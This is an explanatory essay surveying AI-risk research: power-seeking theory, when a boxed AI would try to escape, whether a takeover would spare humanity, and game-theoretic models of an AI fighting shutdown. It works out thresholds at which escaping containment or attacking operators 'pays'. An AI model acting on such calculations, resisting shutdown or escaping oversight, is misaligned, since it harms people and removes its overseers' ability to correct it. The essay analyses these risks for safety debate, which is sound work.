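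The philosopher Christian Tarsney thinks the critics have gone slightly too far. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), he defines power as the range of outcomes an agent can bring about, including the probabilities it can give them. He then considers an agent with random goals and makes three assumptions: no outcome is more likely than another to be the agent's favourite, no set of goals is ruled out in advance, and the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes.

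Tarsney proves that the agent is more likely to choose one position over another if the first lets it do everything it could do in the second, and something more. If the first position extends the agent's abilities in every direction, so that it can do better no matter what it wants, the agent is virtually certain to choose it. Survival roughly fits this description, since a living agent could usually get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing. So does free information, since the agent can always ignore it.

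Real choices rarely take this form, because taking one option usually means giving up another. Tarsney also proves that no ranking of positions by power can cover every case and still predict which position a random agent would be more likely to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. A *veto* lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving each of the others with a chance of 1/3. A *boost* lets the agent raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others with a chance of 1/6.

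An agent that is happy with three of the outcomes and hates the fourth should take the veto, which guarantees an outcome it likes. The boost would give it such an outcome only five times in six. But an agent that wants just one of the outcomes should take the boost, which raises its chance of getting that outcome from 1/3 to 1/2. Which power is greater therefore depends on the agent's goals.

The problem becomes less important as an agent gets closer to *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. For an agent that cares only about outcomes, nothing is better than absolute power, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to predict more about an AI that could realistically take control of everything than about one with many rivals of similar strength. He adds that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent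 seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

This answers part of Thorstad's objection. Bank robbers risk failure, and ordinary people have too little chance of dominating the world to consider trying, so human restraint may partly reflect a lack of opportunity. But Tarsney doesn't argue that real AI systems will have random goals, or that developers will be unable to give them better ones. An AI might also dislike seizing power in itself, just as Thorstad dislikes robbing banks.

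### Leaving the box and destroying people

Outside the box, an AI could still send messages and do many other things. If leaving used no resources and carried no risk, the AI would keep nearly all the options it had inside, which is the case where Tarsney's result is strongest. The result doesn't require the AI to want freedom for its own sake or to have any view about people.

A failed attempt could lead the gatekeeper to shut the AI down. Suppose an AI scores outcomes from 0 to 1, expects 0.9 if it escapes, and expects 0 if it tries and fails. If it expects only 0.2 by staying in the box, it should try to escape when its chance of success is above 22%. If it expects 0.8 inside, it should try only when the chance is above 89%. Better containment makes escape less attractive by lowering the chance of success. A goal that the AI can largely achieve inside the box also makes escape less attractive,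 because the AI then needs a higher chance of success to justify trying. An AI that wanted only to give a correct answer to today's question might have no reason to escape.

An AI that killed everyone could no longer trade with people, learn from them or change its mind, all of which it might be able to do if it left them alive. But living people might also interfere with its plans. Because each course opens some options and closes others, Tarsney's inclusion result doesn't apply to this choice.

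An agent can gain power without taking it from others. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all of whom would accept any topping that one of them proposed. Each friend has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody loses any. But when agents want different things and won't give way, one agent gains power partly by taking it from the others.

The argument that an AI would destroy humanity therefore needs premises that the argument that it would escape doesn't. The AI has to care too little about people, or value the wrong things about them. It also has to gain more from taking their resources than it loses by taking them, and have no better way to get the same resources. In the universe of twenty bits, agents with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 on the humans' region would both have reason to leave a box that kept them from their own region, but only the agent with a weight of 0.3 would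 then burn the humans' region.

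## What it would cost to spare the Earth

The indifferent agent in the universe of twenty bits would burn the humans' region even if it had a million others. Many people find it hard to believe that a real superintelligence would be so thorough. The solar system has seven other planets and a star, and the galaxy has more than a hundred billion stars. An escaped AI could go where resources are far more plentiful and leave people to carry on as before. This hope requires only that the Earth be too small to matter to the AI, even if the AI doesn't care about people.

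The Earth's share of the available energy is small. Writers who agree that an AI takeover would be a disaster disagree about what that small share implies.

### The Earth's share of the sunlight

The Sun shines equally in all directions. By the time its light has travelled the distance *d* to the Earth, 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4π*d*². The Earth blocks a disc with an area of π*r*², where *r* is its radius, 6.4 × 10⁶ metres. The Earth's share of the sunlight is therefore

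π*r*² ÷ 4π*d*² = (6.4 × 10⁶ ÷ 1.5 × 10¹¹)² ÷ 4 ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or slightly under half a billionth.

A very advanced AI might build a *Dyson sphere*, a shell or swarm of collectors that surrounds a star and captures all its light. To let sunlight reach the Earth, the AI would have to leave a hole, which would reduce the energy it collects by half a billionth.

Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* compares leaving a hole for Earth's sunlight to a gift from Bernard Arnault, a businessman with $170 billion. The same share of Arnault's fortune is $77.18, and nobody can expect him to give them $77 merely because he wouldn't miss it. He might buy a $77 cookie, but only because he wanted it, and his wealth alone wouldn't explain the purchase. If he bought random things at $77 each, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion purchases,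 and there are far more possible things to buy.

Yudkowsky accepts that an AI that wanted to keep people alive would need very few resources to do so. A human body uses about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, which is roughly two parts in 10¹⁵ of the Sun's output. Growing food takes much more energy than the food contains, but even a thousand times as much power would be a tiny share of that output. Another page from the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, argues that an AI would spare the 800 gigawatts only if it preferred that outcome, or its consequences, to everything else it could do with the power. Similarly, most people don't buy sugar to keep the nearest anthill in surplus, though they could easily afford it.

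An AI might spare the Earth if its goals required few resources. One that took a few gigawatts and stopped would have no use for a Dyson sphere. Yudkowsky doubts that developers would settle for such a system. If an AI from OpenAI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, he writes, OpenAI would count it as a failure and build another. Companies want AI that can cure cancer, and he argues that training a system on harder and harder problems makes it more tenacious. The chess program Stockfish has no feelings about pawns, but it fights for every one because a general search for winning positions behaves that way. A version that gave pawns away once it was sure of winning would be harder to build. An AI that limited its own effort might also build a more ambitious one to do its work.

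These are good reasons to expect that somebody will eventually build a very ambitious AI, but weaker reasons to expect that the first AI to escape will be one.

### Taking both

People who hope a misaligned AI would ignore humanity assume that it would use space instead of the Earth. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares replies that an AI could use both, as the agent in the regions model does.

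All life on Earth contains around 550 billion tonnes of carbon and would release roughly 2 × 10²² joules if it burned. The Sun gives off that much energy in less than a ten-thousandth of a second, so an AI with a Dyson sphere would gain almost nothing by burning forests. An AI that had only the Earth's energy could burn them to get a faster start, which Soares suggests would let it reach galaxies that the expansion of the universe would otherwise carry out of range. The gain would be small, because the energy in all living things equals only about two days of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs.

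An AI could also kill everyone without intending to and without touching the Earth. Soares writes that life here would freeze if the AI surrounded the Sun or tore it apart. But a Dyson sphere around the Sun might leave the planet fairly warm, because it would eventually give off most of the captured energy as infrared. Plants can't grow on infrared, though, so people would still lose their food.

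### Heat comes before the sphere

Building a Dyson sphere would take an enormous amount of industry, and an escaped AI would have to start with the factories on Earth. In a reply to Soares, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano writes that the by-products of rapid industrial growth are a more important and more plausible danger than a Dyson sphere.

The most basic by-product is heat. Computers turn practically all their electricity into heat, and most other machines do the same with their energy sooner or later. About 174,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth (a terawatt is a million megawatts). The planet reflects some 30% of this and absorbs the remaining 122,000. A tenth of that is 12,200 terawatts. People now use about 20 terawatts, so the number of doublings it would take to add a tenth to the sunlight the Earth absorbs is

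log₂(12,200 ÷ 20) ≈ 9.3.

Human energy use has recently doubled about every 40 years. At that rate, this would take more than three and a half centuries. If AI-run industry doubled its energy use every year, this would take a little over nine years.

The Earth loses heat by radiating it into space, and the radiation increases with the fourth power of the temperature. To shed 10% more heat, the planet's temperature in kelvins must rise by a factor of 1.1^(1/4), or about 1.024. The average surface temperature is 288 K, so the warming is roughly 7 °C, which is more than the world has warmed since the coldest part of the last ice age. This estimate leaves out feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, so the true figure could be two or three times as large. Two further doublings of energy use would bring the warming to about 25 °C without feedbacks.

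At 12,200 terawatts, the AI would use only about three parts in 100 billion of the Sun's output. It would have changed the climate drastically long before it had anything like a Dyson sphere.

This calculation applies to energy from nuclear reactors, fuel or power stations in space. Solar panels on the ground add less heat, because they mostly capture sunlight that the Earth would have absorbed anyway, but at 20% efficiency, panels producing 12,200 terawatts would cover more than twice the planet's land area. An AI could avoid both the heat and the land use by moving its industry into space early, or by growing more slowly until it had done so. Either would take time, and the dispute is largely about how much the AI would value that time.

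### The price of waiting

Christiano complains that Soares gives no numbers. He guesses that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources, mostly by avoiding delay. Keeping the Earth habitable might slow the AI by about a month, though he thinks people who expect AI to develop as abruptly as Soares does should guess hours or days.

An AI would lose so little by waiting a month because the resources at stake are so large. As the universe expands, distant galaxies gradually move out of reach. By a rough estimate, an AI would lose about one part in five billion of the resources it could ever reach for each year it waited, or about one part in 60 billion for each month.

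In his Redwood Research essay on deaths after a takeover, Ryan Greenblatt reaches similar figures. Saving people in shelters while industry ruined the Earth around them would probably delay the AI by less than a month. Preserving the Earth itself would set the AI back more, but probably still by less than a billionth of its long-run resources. *Uploading* people, which means scanning their brains and running the copies on computers, might take about a trillionth. In a discussion of the essay, Greenblatt says that letting people keep a whole star in the long run would set the AI back far less than the initial delay.

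Christiano compares these shares with human spending. The world economy produces around $100 trillion a year, so a trillionth is $100 and a billionth is $100,000. People spend far more than that on protecting nature. He thinks most societies would spend more than a trillionth on treating fictional characters well, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

Yudkowsky and Christiano therefore roughly agree on how little an AI would lose by sparing the Earth. An AI that would lose little need not want to spare it, as the Arnault comparison shows, but a very weak wish to do so could be enough. Christiano says the crux is whether an AI would have such a wish, and he accuses Soares of passing over that question. The gain from taking people's resources is so small that a slight preference for either their survival or their deaths would outweigh it.

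Soares replied that his essay covered only an AI that was utterly indifferent to people, and that whether an AI would be indifferent was a separate question. There is little dispute about the case he covered. Greenblatt also expects everyone to die if AI systems hold all the power and have no reason at all to keep people alive.

### Where slight concern might come from

Training might lead an AI to care a little about humans. Christiano argues that minds form their preferences in messy ways, and that there are many ways to end up caring a little about the civilisation that created you. He knows of no intelligent system that would reliably not care at all. He could accept a 50% chance that an AI would care a little, but thinks 10% is too low. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on LessWrong, suggests that training on human writing might leave an AI with about as much concern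 for humanity as people would have for a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. People probably wouldn't let the octopuses die out if saving them took almost no resources.

Soares thinks that making an AI care about humans even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable and reflects on its goals, is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem", the problem of giving AI the goals its developers intend. He finds it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something *like* humans. But such an AI might replace humanity with an optimised imitation, which Soares doesn't count as survival. People who set out to preserve nature might likewise change it a great deal, for example by ending the suffering of wild animals.

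A reader of Greenblatt's essay objects that all these estimates assume a takeover has already happened. If training had made the AI care about people themselves, the reader argues, it probably wouldn't have taken over, so a takeover is evidence that training failed. Greenblatt answers objections of this kind by saying that a small preference could appear by default, without any serious effort to instil it. People give some weight to what other intelligent beings want, although nobody designed them to. Another reader replies that this generalises from a single example, and that minds formed under different conditions might lack the trait.

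The other possible source is trade with powers beyond the Earth. An AI that expected to meet aliens might keep people alive, or store records of their brains, in case the aliens would trade something for them. Some philosophers discuss *acausal trade*, in which two parties who never communicate each predict what the other would want in return and act accordingly. In the most elaborate version, beings elsewhere who cared about humans could create simulated AIs that wrongly believed they had taken over a planet, and reward the ones that spared its inhabitants. A real AI that couldn't tell whether it was in such a simulation would have a reason to spare humans. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* traces the idea to a 2007 post by Rolf Nelson.

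Sparing people takes so few resources that even an unlikely reward for doing so could matter. Suppose an AI sees a one-in-a-million chance that somebody will give it a thousandth of the resources it hopes to control in return for humanity's survival. The expected reward is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹, or a billionth of those resources, which is about the top of Christiano's range.

Reasoning from tiny chances can support many conflicting conclusions. One of Greenblatt's readers compares the argument to Pascal's wager, which recommends belief in God because the possible reward is infinite, but gives no clear advice if many possible gods want different things. Similarly, some buyers might want people living freely on Earth, while others might prefer them in storage or in a zoo. The AI could sell to the widest range of buyers by storing everyone's brain.

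Soares doesn't rule out a small future for humanity in an alien zoo. He finds it plausible that an AI would sell people's brain states to aliens, but says the more abstract arguments for cooperation between distant minds have looked like "mumbojumbo" whenever he has examined them. In September 2024, because the dispute still seemed unresolved, a LessWrong user posted *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?*

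### When slight concern isn't enough

An AI could care about people and still let them die, depending on what form its concern took. A reader of Greenblatt's essay compares such an AI to someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents. That person spends their whole fruit budget on peaches instead of setting aside 1% for apples. The AI might prefer a world with people to an otherwise identical world without them, but prefer an extra galaxy to keeping the people alive. A galaxy of a hundred billion stars might be only a billionth of everything it could reach.

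Greenblatt agrees that a preference of this kind wouldn't save anyone. He uses "slight concern" to mean a willingness to give up a small *share* of one's resources, however much that share could achieve. He thinks this kind of concern is fairly natural, since even quite utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. The agent in the regions model couldn't have it, because it scores only how each region ends up. Some readers think that advanced AI would be more like that agent, and that caring about shares is a human quirk. Others point out that an AI might care slightly about a vast number of things, and it couldn't devote a billionth of its resources to each of ten billion causes.

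An impatient AI would also give up more by sparing the Earth. Greenblatt considers an AI that would lose more than one part in a million of what it wanted if it were delayed by a month. An AI would reach that threshold if it valued everything only about 0.0012% less for each year it had to wait. If it valued everything 10% less for each year, a month's delay would lose it almost 1% of what it wanted, roughly 500 million times as much as a perfectly patient AI would lose. But Greenblatt expects an impatient AI to be less interested in a slow takeover and more willing to make a deal with people.

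Competition between AIs has a similar effect, and Christiano considers it the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Suppose two rival AIs control equal amounts of industry, and each doubles its industry every month. If one pauses for a month to move people to safety, it will have half as much as its rival. Its share of the total falls from a half to a third, so it loses a sixth of the total instead of one part in 60 billion. If the two could agree to pause together, each would again lose almost nothing.

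Soares expects a single AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly, so he doesn't expect long fights over resources. If he is right, the main way Christiano thinks AI could cause human extinction becomes much less likely, and Soares's own prediction depends even more on the AI having no concern for people.

Finally, an AI might never get around to sparing humanity. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations are very bad at pursuing tiny priorities that take few resources and are unrelated to their other work. He thinks it plausible but unlikely that an AI would neglect humanity like this, since an AI managing a huge industrial expansion might be better able to attend to small matters.

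### Greenblatt's estimate, step by step

Greenblatt's 2025 estimate of what would follow a takeover turns these considerations into numbers. It begins with the danger from industrial expansion:

1. There is about an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a slight motivation to keep people alive, whether from their own preferences or from trade.
2. There is about a 20% chance that a slight motivation fails, because of impatience, competition or neglect. The chance that the motivation exists and works is 0.85 × 0.80, or about 70%.
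3. There is perhaps a 30% chance of a much stronger motivation, worth more than a thousandth of the AIs' resources. This would overcome most of the obstacles, so he lowers the failure rate from 20% to 15%. The result is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%.
4. The AIs might not want rapid industrial growth at all, which improves people's chances a little more. That leaves about a 25% chance that expansion kills a large part of humanity.
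5. Within that 25%, he assigns 15 percentage points to extinction and 10 to cases in which some people survive.

On these figures, expansion would kill about 30% of people on average. Extinction accounts for 15 percentage points of this, other disasters that kill most people for about 7, and milder disasters for about 7.

Greenblatt then adds the deaths that the AIs would cause deliberately. If expansion doesn't wipe humanity out, he expects the struggle for power to kill about a quarter of people on average. Including this and the small chance that the AIs actively want people dead, he estimates about a 25% chance of extinction and an expected death toll of about half of all people.

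Greenblatt doesn't count people as dead if an AI uploads them and they consent, or would accept it after reflection. Many people would count these uploads as deaths. One reader notes that some religious people would rather die than have an AI upload them and trade them to aliens. Greenblatt says that counting every upload without informed consent as a death wouldn't change his numbers much, because keeping people physically alive would take only slightly more resources.

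The result is very sensitive to the first step, the chance that the AI has even slight concern for humans. The reader who saw takeover as evidence of failed training put this chance at no more than 10–15%, with about 1% from preferences formed in training, 1% from trade with humans in other branches of a quantum universe, and 5–10% from trade with aliens. If we replace Greenblatt's 85% with 12% and keep his 15% failure rate, the chance that concern exists and works falls to 0.12 × 0.85, or about 10%. The chance that expansion kills a large part of humanity then rises from 25% to about 90%.

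Greenblatt later became less optimistic. In the discussion under the essay, he put the chance that AIs would care enough for their own reasons at about 35%. He put the chance that trade would be enough of an incentive at about 75%, assuming the AIs cared about such trade and nobody offered more for a different outcome. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.65 × 0.25, or about 84%, almost the same as his original 85%. But he agreed that they are linked. For example, if people on reflection wouldn't bother to rescue other humans, that would be a reason to expect less from both AIs and trading partners. He raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills most people to perhaps 35%, and put the chance of something like extinction at perhaps 25%.

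### Why other estimates differ

Christiano thinks there is about a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people. Greenblatt's 50%, by contrast, is the average share of humanity that would die. Besides races between AIs, Christiano worries about weak AI systems that could win only by killing or threatening people, and about AIs with inconvenient preferences, such as a wish to turn the Earth into a giant data centre. He considers each of these more likely than an AI that kills everyone for their resources because it doesn't care about them at all.

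In *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026), Levin responds to Greenblatt's essay by predicting that superintelligence will kill either very few people or nearly everyone. He gives a 63% chance that it kills under 1% of humanity, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%, and a 29% chance of extinction or a few survivors in zoo-like captivity. Unlike Greenblatt's figures, these don't assume a takeover. If there is a takeover, Levin expects about 89% of people to die.

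| | Extinction, given takeover | Deaths, given takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | about 25% | about 50% of people on average |
| Christiano | no separate figure | about a 50% chance that billions die |
| Levin | about 78%, including a few captive survivors | about 89% of people on average |

Levin doesn't show how he gets 89%, but it matches a simple calculation. If takeover means the 29% and 8% outcomes together, and half of humanity dies in the second, expected deaths are (29 + 4) ÷ 37, or 89% of humanity. The 78% in the table is 29 ÷ 37. This calculation leaves out any takeover in which almost nobody dies. If 10 of Levin's remaining 63 percentage points were takeovers of that kind, expected deaths would fall to 33 ÷ 47, or about 70%. Part of the gap between Levin and Greenblatt may therefore come from what each counts as a takeover.

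Greenblatt and Levin also disagree about whether partial destruction is likely. Greenblatt gives considerable weight to disasters that kill many people and spare the rest. Levin thinks that people who saw the climate becoming unlivable would fight, so the AI would either lose or set out to exterminate them. Hospitals, power grids and armies limit deaths until they collapse, and then deaths rise steeply. Levin also compares the range of outcomes to that of airliner accidents. Most of these accidents kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

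The comparison with air crashes is suggestive, and the Black Death offers another. It killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people and left the rest to recover. But no intelligence directed it, and a superintelligence that wanted to kill the survivors too presumably could.

Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would weigh tradeoffs as carefully as Greenblatt supposes. He writes that when today's AI systems defy people, they are often hallucinating or acting out a malicious character. If more advanced systems failed in similar ways, an AI might kill everyone even if doing so greatly harmed its own interests, so people would not be safe just because sparing the Earth would take few resources.

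No AI takeover has ever happened, so all these probabilities are judgments about how plausible an argument is, and they can change quickly. One commenter on Soares's essay first gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, lowered it to about a third after thinking it over, and later lowered it to 20%.

The writers also disagree about how much the answer matters. Greenblatt thinks that an expected death rate of 90% rather than 25% shouldn't much change what anyone does, since takeover would be terrible either way. Soares cares mainly about what becomes of the wider universe, and says he hasn't thought deeply about whether a few people would survive in a corner of it. Another commenter on his essay objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will die, so anyone who tells them they almost certainly will needs good grounds. Christiano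 regards the chance of billions of deaths as unacceptably high "whether it’s 10% or 50% or 90%".

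## A standoff in which either side may strike first

People can switch an AI off, which gives it a reason to act against them even if it has no use for their land or sunlight. They could also build a second AI with different goals, which might compete with the first for everything its goals require. People can foresee that the AI may act to remove these threats, so each side has a reason to strike first.

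### What an AI gains by fighting

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, asks when an AI would do better to seize control than to stay under human authority. In the model, the AI earns a reward *r* at each time step while it is running. It values a reward one step away at a fraction γ (gamma) of the same reward now, so a γ close to 1 means a patient AI. While people are in charge, there is a chance *p* at each step that they shut it down for good. The AI can end this risk by taking control, which always succeeds but brings a one-off loss *C*.

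Staying under human control is worth *r* ÷ (1 − γ(1 − *p*)) to the AI. Taking control at once is worth γ*r* ÷ (1 − γ) − *C*. Saklakov calls the difference the *confrontation incentive*:

Δ = γ*r* ÷ (1 − γ) − *C* − *r* ÷ (1 − γ(1 − *p*))

The AI gains by fighting if Δ is positive and loses if it is negative.

For a patient AI with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 per step and a 1% chance of shutdown at each step, staying is worth about 50.25 and control is worth 99 before subtracting the penalty for fighting. It gains by fighting if that penalty is below 48.75, or about 49 steps of reward. An AI with γ = 0.5 wouldn't fight even with no penalty and a 50% chance of shutdown at every step, because it would give up the present step's reward and it discounts later rewards too heavily for them to make up the loss.

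Fear of shutdown supplies the whole motive in this model. The table keeps γ at 0.99 and changes only the chance of shutdown.

| Chance of shutdown per step | Value of staying under human control | Highest cost at which fighting pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | fighting never pays |
| 0.1% | 91 | 8 |
| 1% | 50 | 49 |
| 5% | 17 | 82 |

Operators who fear that an AI will fight them can therefore give it a reason to, because their fear makes them more likely to shut it down. Suppose fighting would lose the AI 20 units of value, before counting the benefit of avoiding shutdown. Fighting would then leave it worse off overall if the chance of shutdown is 0.1%, but better off if the chance is 1%.

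The assumption that a takeover always succeeds makes fighting look better than it would be. If a failed attempt leaves the AI with nothing, a 1% chance of shutdown and a cost of 1 mean that it should fight only when its chance of success is above about 52%.

### Why neither side can safely wait

Saklakov then lets people respond. They can trust the AI or shut it down first, and the AI can cooperate or fight. The paper mostly describes the payoffs in words, such as "high" and "very low", so the numbers below are illustrative, except for the AI's rewards when people trust it. The numbers assume a 1% chance of shutdown and a cost of 1.

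| | AI cooperates | AI fights |
|---|---|---|
| People trust it | people 100, AI 50 | people −10,000, AI 98 |
| People strike first | people 40, AI 0 | people −100, AI 10 |

If people trust the AI, it gets 98 by fighting and only 50 by cooperating, so it fights. If people foresee this, they strike first, because −100 is better than −10,000. The AI then fights back, because 10 is better than 0. Both sides end up worse off than if they had kept the peace, but neither can do better by changing course alone, which makes the outcome a *Nash equilibrium*.

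If the loss from fighting rises to 60, the AI gets 39 by fighting people who trust it and 50 by cooperating with them, so peace becomes an equilibrium. Mutual attack also remains stable if the AI would still rather fight back than accept shutdown, and the outcome then depends on what each side expects the other to do.

Saklakov concludes that no stable peace exists if Δ is zero or positive. The zero case needs an extra assumption, because an AI that gains nothing by fighting has no reason to abandon peace, so peace would still be an equilibrium by the usual definition. Saklakov responds that people won't rely on an AI that is indifferent between cooperating and fighting.

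In practice, people wouldn't know Δ, and Saklakov points out that calculating it for a complex AI may take too much computation. With the payoffs in the table, people should strike first if they think there is more than about a 0.6% chance that the AI will fight. Operators might therefore attack a well-behaved AI because they couldn't be sure it wouldn't fight.

An AI could deal with an off switch without fighting. *The Veto Variable* lists compliance, indispensability and influence as alternatives, and argues that an AI would choose among them by comparing their drawbacks. An AI that cared about human welfare would have strong reason not to kill people, but it might still gain by managing the few who have the authority to stop it, which for a boxed AI could mean a single gatekeeper.

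### Many small bargains instead of one fight

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes a legal way out of the standoff. Under current law, an AI is its owner's property. If an AI shares 40% of its company's goals, the company would gain by replacing it with one that shares 80%, and the AI would gain by resisting.

In their model, each side can attack the other or ignore it. If both ignore each other, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither attacked than if both did. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. The figures are illustrative, and any others in the same order would give the same result.

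Threatening to punish the AI wouldn't help, since it already expects people to shut it down. A promise not to shut it down would be hard to believe, because people could gain by breaking it later. A peace treaty would have the same weakness, since a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it.

Courts can enforce small contracts, however. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue when they are harmed. In their model, each side gains 3 from each exchange, so after 1,667 exchanges each has 5,001, slightly more than it could get from a surprise attack.

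Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the lower value an agent puts on later rewards, and say that including it would generally just require more exchanges. That is true only for an extremely patient agent. With γ = 0.99, an endless series of gains of 3 is worth 3 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 300, so no number of exchanges would match 5,000. Peace would require a γ above 0.9994 or, with γ still at 0.99, gains of more than 50 per exchange.

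Patience therefore makes fighting more attractive in Saklakov's model, where the AI earns the same reward at each step with or without people, but less attractive in Salib and Goldstein's, where people produce part of the AI's future gains. Which model is the better guide depends largely on whether people would have anything to offer the AI.

Trade also doesn't remove the bad outcome, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. The new game is therefore a *stag hunt*, in which cooperation gives the best result, but only if both sides choose it. Salib and Goldstein argue that legal rights would help here as well, by showing the AI that people intend to cooperate. They would not grant it rights to privacy, self-improvement or unlimited copying, because these could hide or suddenly change the balance of power.

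Salib and Goldstein's evidence that trade promotes peace comes from human conflicts. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomized trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany traded heavily until they went to war in 1914. Gains from trade also don't always restrain the stronger party. They themselves mention the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the wealth of Jewish merchants and damaged the country's trade.

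### Is one turn each too simple?

Totschnig (2025) uses a stag hunt in which each player has one turn, and concludes that humanity's best option is to surrender first, provided that the AI is likely enough to have cooperative motives. In *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, Mossakowski and Grass (2026) object that such a game is "not complex enough" to represent relations between people and AI. They argue that people could instead show over time that they are willing to cooperate, while gradually giving a developing AI more independence, as parents do with a child.

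Mossakowski and Grass also suggest looking beyond self-interested players to a *Berge equilibrium*, in which each side does what is best for the other. This requires each side to know what the other wants, believe that the other is trying to help, and be able to detect betrayal. They accept that current AI development meets none of these conditions.

The objection also applies to Saklakov's model, in which the AI decides once whether to fight. It applies less to Salib and Goldstein's, in which the players trade repeatedly. But repetition restrains people in ordinary life because the victim of a betrayal can respond. If an attack permanently removes the other side's power, the victim can't respond, so a one-shot game is a fair model of the decision to attack. Earlier rounds can still build trust, but they can also give a patient AI time to prepare.

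### Comparative advantage and its limits

An AI that was better than people at everything might still gain by trading with them. Economists explain this with *comparative advantage*, the ability to make something while giving up less of something else than another producer would. Yudkowsky discusses the idea in his essay on sunlight, where he asks whether people could pay a superintelligence to spare the Earth.

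His illustration uses two countries that make hot dogs and buns. Suppose the stronger country takes 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while the weaker one takes 10 hours for each batch. Both want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, the stronger country needs 18 + 8 = 26 hours and the weaker one needs 30 + 20 = 50.

Now suppose the stronger country trades 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. It makes 60 buns in 16 hours and 15 hot dogs in 9, or 25 hours in total. The weaker country makes 45 hot dogs in 45 hours and no buns. Both get what they wanted with less work, even though the stronger country makes both goods faster.

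The calculation compares trading with not trading but leaves out a third option, taking the weaker country's land. Yudkowsky points out that Europeans did not always do better by trading with Native Americans and leaving them their land, because "Their labor wasn't necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on." The law also assumes that the workers will continue to exist. It didn't protect horses once cars and tractors arrived. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from about 26 million in the late 1910s to about 3 million in 1960.

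Suppose the energy needed to keep one person alive and working could run a machine that does twice as much work. Hiring the person may be better for the AI than ignoring them, but taking the energy is better still. Salib and Goldstein accept this, writing that if energy is what limits the AI, it will have an incentive to take the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

They are more hopeful about an AI that is short of computer chips, because people don't need chips to live. Their example is an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible. Computing time spent steering repair robots is time not spent finding primes, so the AI might pay people to maintain its machines. A more capable AI would find more primes per hour and so lose more by doing its own repairs. It might also build new power stations, which would make energy less scarce. But the AI would have reason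 to pay people only while they can do something useful without using much of whatever it is short of, and while it can't build cheap machines to do the same work.

### Wolves, bees and plankton

Another argument for peace comes from biology. Ethiopian wolves hunt rodents among gelada monkeys and leave the young monkeys alone, although these would be easy prey. Zoologists suspect that both species benefit, because the monkeys make it easier to catch rodents and the wolves keep other predators away. Biologists call such relationships *mutualism*. People protect bees because bees pollinate crops. People also avoid jellyfish instead of exterminating them, and rarely think about plankton.

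On this view, a misaligned AI would most likely cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them, because powerful agents with conflicting goals usually do one of these things. Greater ability would make it easier for the AI to kill people, but also easier to work around them or with them, so we can't tell from its ability alone which it would choose. Humans might happily hire ants to inspect narrow pipes but have no way to make the offer, whereas an AI could talk to people.

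The examples come from species that survived, which makes coexistence look safer than it is. People have wiped out many others, often without meaning to, by clearing the forests they lived in. Bees also can't threaten people the way people could threaten an AI, by switching it off or building a rival to it, so people have no strategic reason to attack them. And bees are safe partly because people have no cheap substitute for pollination. An AI might be much better at finding substitutes for human work.

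### How the motive changes with power

A weak AI needs people to operate power stations, make chips and replace broken parts. While Meta was training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, mostly because of hardware problems. An AI that killed the people who make repairs before it had machines to replace them might not keep running for long.

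But a weak AI also has the most to fear, since people can shut it down. Salib and Goldstein think the danger of a deliberate war is greatest with moderately powerful systems, which have some chance of winning but could also lose. People can reliably control weaker systems. Much stronger ones have little to fear from a war and perhaps nothing to gain from trade. In that case, Salib and Goldstein write, humanity would die whether or not the AIs had legal rights.

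Christiano and Greenblatt, by contrast, think a weaker AI is more likely to kill people deliberately, because it may need to do so to win. An AI that is almost certain to win anyway gains little from killing them.

Suppose an AI values success at 100 and cares enough about people to count mass killing as a loss of 1. If killing raises its chance of success from 30% to 50%, it gains 20 and loses 1, so it kills. If killing raises the chance from 99% to 99.5%, it gains only 0.5, so it spares people. An AI with no concern for people would kill in both cases. Salib and Goldstein's bleak view of very powerful systems therefore depends on whether such an AI would care about people even slightly, which Soares and Christiano disagreed about.

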